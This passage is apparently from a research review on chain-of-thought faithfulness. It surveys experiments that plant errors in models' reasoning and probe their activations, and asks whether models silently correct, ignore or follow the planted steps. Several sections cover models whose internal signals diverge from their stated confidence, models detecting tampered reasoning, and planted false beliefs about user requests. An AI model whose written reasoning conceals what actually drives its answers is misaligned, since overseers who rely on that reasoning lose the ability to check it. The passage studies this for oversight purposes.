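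All three readings also predict that errors will affect the answer more often on harder questions. With larger numbers in the pencil sum, a model is less likely to have settled on the answer before writing, to detect a false product, or to get the answer directly from the question. A question's difficulty therefore helps predict whether the answer will stay the same after an error is inserted, but it doesn't show which reading explains why.

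### Matching the task and the error

GSM8K was both Gemma's easiest task and the only one where the inserted errors were numerical. To separate the two factors, Jia and Mu inserted false statements into Gemma's GSM8K chains and numerical errors into its solutions to the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

| Type of error | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic (%) |
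|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Numerical errors changed answers 16 times as often on the harder arithmetic as on GSM8K. Part of that gap arises because the GSM8K rate averages two kinds of edit. Most of the numerical edits there swapped an operation, which changed only 2.6% of answers, while edits to a number changed 8.6%. When the researchers varied the size of the changed numbers, the rate on the harder problems was roughly 8 to 11 times the rate on GSM8K. Llama showed a similar contrast, changing about 12% of its answers on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic.

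The type of error matters more than Jia and Mu's summary suggests. On multistep arithmetic, a numerical error changed the answer more than three times as often as a false statement did. But in four MMLU subjects, including abstract algebra and college mathematics, numerical errors changed only 7.4% to 18.6% of answers. Gemma's accuracy in those two subjects was below 40%, and false statements changed about half of its answers there. Numerical errors did not propagate simply because the questions were hard. They probably had to affect a number that the model needed later in its calculation.

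Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8% of the explained variation in their statistical model of 28,584 Gemma continuations to difficulty, and 0.8% to the type of error. The published rates imply that the statistical model explains only about 11% of the total variation in whether an answer was wrong. Only one continuation in seven contained a numerical error, and over half of those were on GSM8K, so the type of error was unlikely to account for much of the variation.

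The split also depends on how the researchers measured difficulty. They used a four-level scale, with multistep arithmetic alone at the hardest level. Putting all of BIG-Bench Hard in one level reduced difficulty's share to 97.1%, and entering difficulty before error type reduced it to 96.7%. Neither change is large, but both versions keep the same ordering of tasks. That ordering is questionable because false statements changed fewer answers on multistep arithmetic, supposedly the hardest task, than on all but two of the 18 BIG-Bench Hard tasks that Jia and Mu list.

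The size of a numerical error made hardly any difference to how often Gemma's answer changed. Adding 1 to a number changed 6.1% of answers on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Doubling the number changed 5.9% and 66.4%, and doubling it and adding 3 changed 8.6% and 64.5%. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus recovered much more often from errors of 101 than from errors of 1 in the experiments by Yee and colleagues. If Gemma had been rejecting numbers because they looked implausible, it should have recovered more often from larger errors.

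This is some evidence against silent correction in Gemma, but only the kind that relies on plausibility, because a model that recalculates the step would detect errors of every size equally well. The range of error sizes was also narrow, since changing 8 to 9, 16 or 19 is much less conspicuous than changing it to 109.

The flat response doesn't rule out the possibility that any disruption makes Gemma fail on hard arithmetic, although Jia and Mu conclude that it does. If even the smallest edit made the model fail, the rate would be flat too. The 18.6% rate for false statements is better evidence against that possibility, because those edits interrupted the same kind of problem and usually left the answer intact.

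### Right answers that the software scored as wrong

Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels. The annotators always agreed with each other about whether the answer was wrong, but on BIG-Bench Hard they often disagreed with the software. In a random sample, they found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations (24%), while the automatic labels gave 11 (44%). The software had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the model's answer.

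In a separate check, 14 of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as error propagation had the right answer. If the same proportion held throughout, Gemma's error-propagation rate on the benchmark would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, barely above its 22.3% on MMLU. This mislabelling may partly explain rates such as 96.8% on a task about geometric shapes. The three benchmarks keep their original order in the random sample, with 0 of 8 on GSM8K, 4 of 27 on MMLU and 6 of 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, but the sample is too small to establish a difference between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

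The comparison between MMLU subjects doesn't depend on BIG-Bench Hard, and Jia and Mu consider it their cleanest evidence. The 64.5% for numerical errors on multistep arithmetic is probably unaffected by this problem too, because those answers are whole numbers, but the annotators didn't check any of those continuations.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the inserted error. To test this, the researchers measured what share of the tokens introduced by the edit reappeared in the continuation. The share was higher when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the models did use the error. But on BIG-Bench Hard, only 1.7% reappeared after error propagation and 0.8% after silent bypass.

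### What counts as silent bypass

The line between silent bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu re-sorted 15,336 continuations with four sets of instructions, and the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In many of the disputed cases, the model uses the right value without comment, as when it writes "96 - 20 = 76" after the planted 98. The main instructions counted this as self-correction. The human annotators wanted some sign that the model had registered the error, and they moved 86 of 119 supposed self-corrections into silent bypass.

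The label "silent bypass" therefore covers both decorative steps and silent corrections, and a model with redundant routes to the answer can produce the same text. Jia and Mu attribute Gemma's 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K to arithmetic shortcuts that don't use the edited chain, but a label based on the text can't establish that cause. Yee and colleagues would have counted some of these continuations as visible recoveries, because the model restated the right value.

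In one of the printed examples, the final answer is the same whether or not Gemma follows the inserted error. The edited step claims that not(True) is True. Gemma then evaluates "not(True) and False" as "False and False", which is False. Following the claim would have given "True and False", which is also False. Only the intermediate line shows that Gemma used the right value. It may have rejected the claim or never used it.

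*When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in AI agents that received false results from their tools while solving math problems. Some agents silently recomputed the correct answer, so their rate of reporting errors understates how often they corrected them. But in 11 of 55 trials in one condition, the agent repeated the same tool call and got the true result because the fault was temporary, so it could have recovered without detecting the error.

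Even directly measuring a step's usefulness may not settle whether the model needed it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step changes the model's chance of answering correctly, and notes that a step might add nothing either because the outcome is overdetermined or because the step contains nothing useful.

### Reading and steering the model's activations

Jia and Mu also trained probes to identify the three types from Gemma's activations before, at and after the edited step. Their best probe was correct 75.3% of the time, 8.1 percentage points better than always guessing the most common type. An earlier version had scored 99.9%, but only because the keyword rules had produced labels that closely followed the kind of error inserted, so the probe had learned to recognise the edit.

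The improved probe may partly detect which task the model was given. Nearly all GSM8K continuations were labelled as bypass, so a probe could predict bypass from signs of a grade-school word problem, without detecting how the model treated the error. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) warns that high probe scores across many problems can come from differences between the problems. Researchers need to compare such scores with predictions from the question alone, or test the probe on different attempts at the same problem.

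Measured against human labels, Jia and Mu's bypass probe did 21 points better than always guessing bypass on MMLU, no better on GSM8K and 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU result suggests that the probe detected something useful. But its training labels grouped decorative steps with silent corrections, so even a perfect version of this probe couldn't distinguish them.

The researchers then tried to change Gemma's behaviour by pushing its activations along the direction that a probe associated with error propagation. They tested 66 silent bypasses and 66 error-propagation cases at 11 strengths. No silent bypass turned into a wrong answer at any strength, and about 94% of the error-propagation cases stayed wrong. Combining eight directions worked slightly better and changed 14 of 57 error-propagation cases at the strongest setting.

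This is weak evidence against a mechanism that switches the model between using its written steps and reaching the answer another way. Random pushes had equally little effect, so the pushes may have been too small to matter. A direction that helps predict a behaviour also may not control it. However, Zhao and colleagues changed many answers in other small models using a direction derived from steps with high and low measured influence.

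### The DeepSeek exception and larger models

The distilled DeepSeek model doesn't fit the relation between difficulty and error propagation. It was less accurate on GSM8K than on MMLU, yet only 5.1% of its GSM8K answers and 2.7% of its MMLU answers were wrong after an error. Llama was more accurate on GSM8K but had more than twice as much error propagation there. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training gave the DeepSeek model a habit of checking its work. They also note that they kept only its longer solutions, which excluded many easy MMLU questions.

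Their set-up allows a simpler explanation. This model reasons at length in a separate section before writing a numbered solution, and the researchers inserted errors only into the solution. If the earlier reasoning stayed in the context, the model could have copied the answer it had already worked out there. It could then easily have recovered from an error in the solution, even on a difficult question.

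The model's measured accuracy is also a poor guide to what was difficult for it. It scored 38.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public results. Jia and Mu always took the most likely next token, whereas the public tests used some randomness. Changing the prompt format did not remove the gap. The exception still shows that accuracy alone doesn't predict error propagation across models, but it isn't clean evidence that reasoning training produces more correction.

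These three models each have at most about nine billion parameters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between easy and hard questions in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations as it reasoned. For comparison, they had another language model read the chain of thought so far and judge whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

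On MMLU, the probes could predict the answer near the start, well before a reader of the chain could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer usually became predictable more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the chain grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

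These results suggest that larger models also need less written reasoning on easier questions. They don't show how such models respond to an inserted error, because the researchers didn't insert any. A model that forms an answer early could still abandon it after reading a false step.

### The question stays in view

Jia and Mu chose the continuation test partly because they believed it would stop the model from working out the answer again from the question. They contrast it with asking for the final answer in a new turn. But continuing in the same turn leaves the question in the context, where the model can use it for every token it writes. In their example of self-correction, the model writes that "the problem says 3, not 7", which it can only get from the question.

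Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to remove this direct route. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, so an ordinary model can use both the question and the chain when it writes the answer. They blocked attention from the answer to the question and trained models to follow altered chains. Together, the changes improved their combined measure of faithfulness by an average of 37% over the strongest competing methods. Some trace of the question still remains, because the model formed its activations for the chain while the question was available.

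The continuation test also lets the model write the missing calculation again. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by accuracy with a chain, so a GSM8K problem may count as easy even if the model can't solve it without writing. *The Last Word Often Wins* requires a question-only control before anyone interprets an unchanged answer. It reports one test in which accuracy on GSM8K was 6% without a chain and 97% with one. Gemma may have been able to ignore the edited line while still needing the new steps it wrote afterward.

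Starting again often works, at least in small models. Bulut compared continuing an unedited partial solution with solving the problem from scratch, using two open models and 89 MATH problems. Only 1 of the 178 model-problem pairs had a partial solution that more fresh computation couldn't replace. Partial solutions still saved work, since continuing did better than restarting in all nine cases that allowed a direct comparison at the same amount of text.

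But room to redo the calculation doesn't seem to explain all the recoveries. In Gemma, errors a quarter of the way through the chain changed 33.5% of answers, while errors three quarters of the way through changed 22.5%. If recovery depended mainly on having this room, later errors should have changed more answers. Perhaps Gemma could recover the right value from the correct steps it had already written. The comparison can't establish this, because later errors also leave less of the solution to write.

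An older experiment came closer to hiding the question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. In one format, the assistant wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In another, it divided the question into subquestions and answered them in the same context. In a third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context.

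The researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model regenerate the rest of the reasoning, and then asked for the final answer.

| Format | Answers changed by an error (%) | Accuracy without an error (%) | Original question visible when answering subquestions | Original question visible for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 9.6 | 86.0 | No subquestions | Yes |
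| Subquestions in one context | 28.7 | 85.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 33.6 | 81.8 | No | Yes |

In every format, the contexts in which the model wrote subquestions and gave the final answer included the original question. Only the separate contexts for answering subquestions left it out. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model depended more on its text when it used subquestions, but it could still have answered directly from the original question. Most of the increase in dependence also appeared when the model used subquestions without separate contexts.

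On the same questions, the model changed its answer about three times as often when it wrote its reasoning as subquestions, with almost no loss of accuracy. So the ease of the questions can't fully explain the low rate with ordinary chains. The subquestion format may have made the model rely more on its written reasoning. It may also have made the inserted errors more consequential, because a false answer to a subquestion often bears directly on the final choice, while a mistake in an ordinary chain can be easier to ignore.

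One of the ordinary chains was about what happens to someone who sees a full moon. After an inserted claim that the person would turn into a werewolf, the model wrote that nothing special happens and kept its original answer. As in the Paris example, the model presumably knew the truth and never mentioned the contradiction.

Separate contexts didn't prevent this kind of recovery. In another question, about how to describe a shoe changing form at a certain heat level, the inserted error was that this was not its melting range. The model then wrote a new subquestion that listed the answer options again, and the reply included "the melting range". When the model saw the original question again in the final step, it chose the melting range.

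## Whether the model noticed the error

A model must register an error in some way to correct it silently, but it can miss the error and still give the same answer if the step was decorative or if it had a redundant route to the answer. Silent correction would therefore be a more plausible explanation for unchanged answers if models often noticed planted errors.

The easiest sign to look for is an objection in the text, since a model that notices a planted error may write "wait" or "that's not right." A silent correction leaves no such sign. Visible objections show only that a model can notice errors of that kind while it reasons, but this makes it more plausible that the model sometimes notices them without comment.

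### What models write after an interruption

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) looked for such signs in nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each chain of thought 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times, which produced about 2.9 million continuations.

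Two of the changes were meant to be harmless: a correct next step written by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead, with a plausible but wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The main measure, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. It was close to 100% in most conditions, but lower for the smallest model and for early interruptions. The table shows the change in length after two kinds of step. It also shows accuracy on the logic problems after one wrong step and after five, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each wrong step and the next.

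| Model | Change in length, correct step from another model (%) | Change in length, wrong step (%) | Accuracy, one wrong step (%) | Accuracy, five wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 1.5B | 13.8 | 32.2 | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 7B | -0.3 | 8.8 | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, Llama 8B | 4.6 | 20.0 | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 9.4 | 18.1 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
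| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 14B | 1.1 | 10.4 | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 403.6 | 390.3 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 32B | 5.0 | 13.7 | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep 32B | 5.7 | 9.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.0 | 16.4 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The accuracy figures don't help us choose between the three readings, but the response lengths are more informative. The same outside model wrote both the correct and the wrong steps, yet eight of the nine reasoning models wrote more after the wrong ones, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The error itself therefore seems to have affected what they did next. The difference doesn't measure only whether the model noticed the error, because a correct step also saves the model some work, and a model that follows a wrong step for a while before turning back will write more too.

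Inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the chain by between 53% and 665%, and in every model it added more than a wrong step did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after any inserted step, wrong or correct, so the interruption itself must have disturbed it.

Some of the steps inserted as errors may have been correct. In the printed example, the problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the number equal to nine times the number minus 12, which is correct because putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number adds 500. One example doesn't show how common such steps were, but each would make the models look more robust than they are.

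### Whether doubt is a sign of error detection

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that the models often expressed doubt just after an interruption. To measure this, they had a language model classify the next 20 sentences. In undisturbed chains, it marked 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt. After an interruption, the proportion rose sharply, most of all for noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Chains that ended in the right answer contained slightly more doubt.

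The classifier was instructed to mark a sentence as doubtful if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained either an error or irrelevant information. In a validation test, it also marked 12% of the sentences without doubt as doubtful, so a large part of the 0.153 baseline may not be doubt. Two of the ten largest groups of sentences it marked as doubtful are ordinary mathematics, such as a line about the greatest common divisor of two equal numbers.

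A more serious problem is that a correct step can prompt the same words, so "Wait" can begin a check without indicating what the check will find. In the 5-in-front problem, the researchers inserted a correct line in which another model had written the new number as 500 + 10a + b. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model responded, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and explained why. It had evidently reacted to something other than an error. Perhaps the line's style was unfamiliar, or perhaps the model checks any step that arrives abruptly. By contrast, when the inserted line was a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model rejected it and restated the condition from the problem.

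Evidence on whether doubt helps models recover also comes from paraphrasing the chain, which lowered the proportion of doubtful sentences to 0.076 and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues infer that the rewriting removed a habit of self-checking. They may be right, but paraphrasing also shortened most models' reasoning, by around 60% in several of them, and shorter reasoning can fail for other reasons. A second language model also judged 2% to 8% of the paraphrases not equivalent to the original.

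The researchers then forced the models to express doubt by adding "Wait" after each change to the logic chains. This raised majority robustness by less than one percentage point on average after a wrong step, and by about one point at most after an invented fact. It raised robustness by 7 to 21 points when the inserted text had started the model on an unrelated topic. Most models had little room to improve after a wrong step, so the test can't show that doubt is useless there. But it gives little support to the idea that models recover from errors by doubting, though doubt may help them return to the subject.

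### Who continues the chain

In another test, von Recum and colleagues interrupted a chain 30% of the way through and passed it to a different model. The table gives majority robustness.

| Model that wrote the chain | Continued by distilled DeepSeek 1.5B (%) | Continued by distilled DeepSeek 8B (%) | Continued by QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | 65.3 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B | 67.5 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
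| QwQ-32B | 67.1 | 93.8 | 99.3 |

Changing the model that continued the chain changed the result by around 30 points, while changing the model that wrote the original changed it by about three at most. A strong model could be good at finding errors in anyone's reasoning, or simply good at solving the problem again in the 70% of the chain still to be written.

This second explanation is hard to dismiss because of how the problems were chosen. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, so that a later failure would more likely be due to the interruption. This is sensible in a study of robustness, but it excludes the problems where starting again from the question would have failed. Those are the problems that could show whether a model repaired the written step or reached its answer without it.

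The same researchers also tested whether models can find the first mistake in a finished chain when asked to. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44% of cases, a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model in 89%, and OpenAI's o3 in 91%. On sorting words alphabetically, the figures were 35%, 31% and 64%. These rates are so far above Saffarini's near-zero detection rates that how a model is asked must matter a great deal. They also make it unlikely that recent reasoning models are unable to detect planted arithmetic errors.

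### Correcting a step or following it

A model should keep its answer if it openly rejects an error, and change its answer to match if it accepts the error. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) built this expectation into their measure. They tested six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU.

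The planted steps misquoted the answer options. Some moved the labels, so that the text under A stood under B, while others altered the correct option to make it wrong. The ordinary version of a step reads as if the model were checking the options again, while the announced version contains the words "a reliable external correction has just come in". Another language model then judged whether the continuation explicitly corrected the step or followed it. Xiong and colleagues counted a response as faithful if the model corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion as the step required.

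The table gives the range of faithful responses across the six models.

| Planted step | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels moved, ordinary wording | 29–46 | 24–52 |
| Correct option altered, ordinary wording | 48–57 | 61–75 |
| Labels moved, announced as a correction | 40–69 | 49–80 |
| Correct option altered, announced as a correction | 58–69 | 63–73 |

When the option labels changed without announcement, every model failed on more than half of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Models did better when the change was announced, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the wording made them look at the options again. Models met the standard much more often when they explicitly corrected the inserted error than when they followed it.

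Neither category covers silent correction. The judge had to label a continuation as following whenever the model neither objected nor restated the original options, even if it then used the right ones. In one printed case, QwQ-32B was answering a question about the percentage of children aged 13 to 15. Before the edit, it chose "B) 19%". The planted list put 19% under C, but the model considered another option and then chose "B) 19%" again, without mentioning the new labels. Xiong and colleagues describe this as implicitly reverting to the original mapping and count it as unfaithful. It could be a silent correction, but QwQ-32B could also have reused a label from the question without taking in the planted list.

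A model can also notice an error and still change its answer. In a question about the median international income, the inserted step changed one option from $1,000 to $1,500. QwQ-32B wrote that the user had provided different options, then switched its answer from C to B. Someone who looked only at the answers would record this as error propagation, although the model had explicitly rejected the error.

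A second experiment comes closer to testing what models can do without writing. Xiong and colleagues added a false conclusion to the end of the reasoning, then either let the model explain its answer or made it answer immediately. On GPQA-Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model adopted a bluntly stated false conclusion 23% of the time when it could explain and 77% of the time when it couldn't, so most of its recoveries must have needed new written reasoning. QwQ-32B adopted the conclusion 17% of the time with an explanation and 12% without one. It could evidently disregard the false conclusion without writing anything, either because it noticed the conflict or because it had settled on an answer earlier in the reasoning.

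### Reading the right value from a model's activations

Researchers can look for silent corrections by training probes on the network's activations. If a probe can predict information for new examples, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. For the pencil sum, a probe would ideally predict 96 from the activations just after the text has given 98.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found something similar for errors that a model made itself. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, before it wrote the result. Probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy. Other probes predicted the first digit of the true sum with over 90% accuracy, even though the model's answers were wrong in half of the examples.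 The researchers could usually tell whether the model was about to make a mistake by comparing the two predicted digits.

The probe might have done the addition itself, since the activations also contain the two numbers to be added. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that probes could recover the digits of those numbers from an early layer with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could recover the sum only from later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have managed it as soon as the numbers were available. This argument is reasonable, though later layers may also arrange the numbers in a way that makes them easier for a probe to add. The researchers conclude only that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the right result.

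The probes also detected wrong steps in written chains for addition-only word problems, with 80% to 90% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a probe had flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without introducing errors into any correct ones. So a network can hold some information about the right value while it writes the wrong one. Such information is part of what silent correction requires, but in these cases the model made the correction only after someone prompted it.

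### Signals that a solution will fail

Other probes predict whether a model's reasoning will reach the right answer, without identifying that answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters, which often reach several provisional answers before choosing one. Probes could distinguish right provisional answers from wrong ones, to some extent even before the model had written them. They worked less well on an ordinary Llama model than on its reasoning counterpart, so training on long chains of thought may strengthen the signal the probes detect.

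Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that models internally detect their errors while expressing confidence in the result. They tested nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 on complete solutions. When asked, this model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

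After only the first step of the solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of what the model conceals. But the text classifier relied on word frequencies, and a better one might have scored higher on the same text. The probe's score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84.

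More importantly, the first step usually came before any mistake, so a signal there can predict an error but usually can't be detecting one. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising hard problems, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe gave the wrong solutions higher error scores in three of four standard models. The difference was slight in the fourth, and it was reversed in a distilled DeepSeek model, though with only 14 usable problems. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain everything, but it could explain much of the first-step result.

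### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a text that assigned the word "apple" to one key and, after some filler, "banana" to another. They then asked for the first key's word. Small open models often named the wrong word. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe could still recover the right word from the activations on 74% of these failed trials, compared with about 2% by chance.

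The same could happen after an inserted error. Suppose a probe reads 96 after the planted 98, and the model answers 76. The model may have subtracted 20 from that 96, as silent correction requires. Or it may have computed 96 as a by-product of reading the question and reached 76 another way. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the internal value and see whether the answer changes with it.

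Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using their error signal. Shifting activations away from the error direction improved accuracy by four points at most, and a strong shift lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score worked less well than a majority vote. Having the model try again lowered accuracy by three points, but retrying only the answers that were wrong raised it by one. The signal evidently helps little when the model can't produce the right value.

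Yuan and colleagues also tried activation patching, copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. When they blended the two sets of activations equally, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0% because its output lost all coherence. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it registers an error but can't correct it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an intervention that disrupts the whole computation can't show what one signal within it was doing. The failed interventions support only the weaker conclusion that the model hasn't been shown to use the signal.

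Nearly all of these probes were also trained on errors that the models made themselves. A model that miscalculates 12 x 8 may have a wrong or confused internal value, but when an experimenter inserts 98 as the answer, the model may still have the correct value, 96, to compare it with. Planted errors could therefore be easier for the model to detect, and a probe trained on natural errors might miss the model's response to them. Jia and Mu did probe the response to planted errors, but their labels put decorative steps and silent corrections in the same class.

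### The same error in someone else's words

Whether a model acts on an error can depend on whose error it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model reached the right answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

Blind spot = 1 − P(right answer, error in model's reply) / P(right answer, error in user's message)

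The blind spot, which is the proportional drop in correct answers when the error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that reached the right answer on 80% of problems with the error in the user's message would do so on about 28% with the error in its own reply. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

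Tsui's measure counts any right final answer, even if the model never mentions the error. So these models weren't silently correcting most of the errors in their own replies, or their scores would have been higher. They also weren't ignoring the errors, since these usually led to wrong final answers. Error propagation is poor evidence that a model couldn't detect the mistake, because the same model could often overcome it when someone else seemed to have made it.

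Part of the gap may come from the layout of the conversation. In one example, the planted reply is that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ends its turn there. When the user makes the same claim, the model has to write a reply, which gives it an obvious chance to disagree. Adding "Wait" after the error, which also makes the model write more, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This effect is much larger than the one von Recum and colleagues found for wrong steps in reasoning models, which often write "Wait" unprompted. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, at least half of the examples contained no such words, while in two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

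Natural errors were much harder to catch. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the rest were probably too difficult for the models to catch. The result is another reason not to assume that a model that catches planted errors will also catch its own.

### Recognising a step as foreign

The inserted-error test relies on the model treating the planted line as its own. If the model recognises that it didn't write the line, it may discard it without checking the arithmetic. In the pencil sum, it would skip the line with 98, multiply 12 by 8 again, and then go on to answer 76. It would have noticed the insertion but not necessarily the error, and we could learn little from the result about how it uses lines it wrote itself.

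Models seem to recognise inserted text only some of the time. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues) found that this ability was inconsistent and shallow, and that models rarely mentioned tampering in ordinary conversation. In the later benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of planted replies that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. A planted preference is a different kind of clue from a wrong multiplication result, so we can't assume the same rates for arithmetic.

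Napa and colleagues directly tested whether four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect edits to their chains of thought. Without a warning that the chain might have been edited, the models did no better than chance. When told that a step had been inserted, they located an irrelevant one in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model. But in a related test, when the inserted step was relevant but didn't follow from the others, detection fell well below chance. A line like 12 x 8 = 98 is relevant to its problem, so models may well accept it as their own.

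A model could also react to foreign text without being able to report it. Von Recum and colleagues trained classifiers on activations that could separate paraphrased chains from the model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy. The network therefore processes the two differently, though the classifiers may only be detecting style differences visible in the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to look for such differences, including whether its opening felt like its own voice. A model that judges a statement by its style could reject a true one that sounds odd or accept a false one that sounds familiar.

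A model can also notice a conflict and blame the wrong source for it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted false beliefs about what the user had asked for. In one case, the user had asked about blockchain and the planted topic was mitochondria. The model identified blockchain as what the user wanted, supposed that the user had written "mitochondria" by mistake, and wrote about mitochondria anyway. When the researchers added a warning, the reasoning showed more signs of struggle with the conflict, but the model still followed the planted topic. This is the reverse of a silent correction, because the discrepancy appeared in the model's chain but its behaviour did not change.

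## Whether the result depends on how the test is built

An answer can also stay right because the edited text still contains it. Suppose the pencil chain has three lines: 12 x 8 = 96, then 96 - 20 = 76, then "The answer is 76." The experimenter changes the first line to 12 x 8 = 98, leaves the other two alone, and asks for the answer. A model that copies the last line will answer 76 without correcting anything or going back to the question. The result doesn't show whether the model needed the multiplication when it wrote the chain.

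Copying can also make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. If the experimenter leaves the steps alone and changes the last line to "The answer is 78", a model that copies that line will answer 78. The table shows the answers two simple strategies would give for different edits.

| Chain shown to the model | Answer if it copies the last line | Answer if it calculates from the first line |
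|---|---|---|
| First line says 98, other lines unchanged | 76 | 78 |
| Steps unchanged, last line says 78 | 78 | 76 |
| First line says 98, later lines changed to match | 78 | 78 |
| First line says 98, later lines removed | No answer to copy | 78 |

### Removing the answer line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia measured how much copying affects completed-chain tests. The chains were GSM8K's own solutions, which typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each chain into thirds and corrupted the steps in one third by swapping operations and adding 1 to numbers. In a second version of the chains, Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler sentence. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

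| Part corrupted | With answer line (%) | Without answer line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 |
| First third | 98 | 94 |
| Middle third | 97 | 90 |
| Last third | 21 | 92 |

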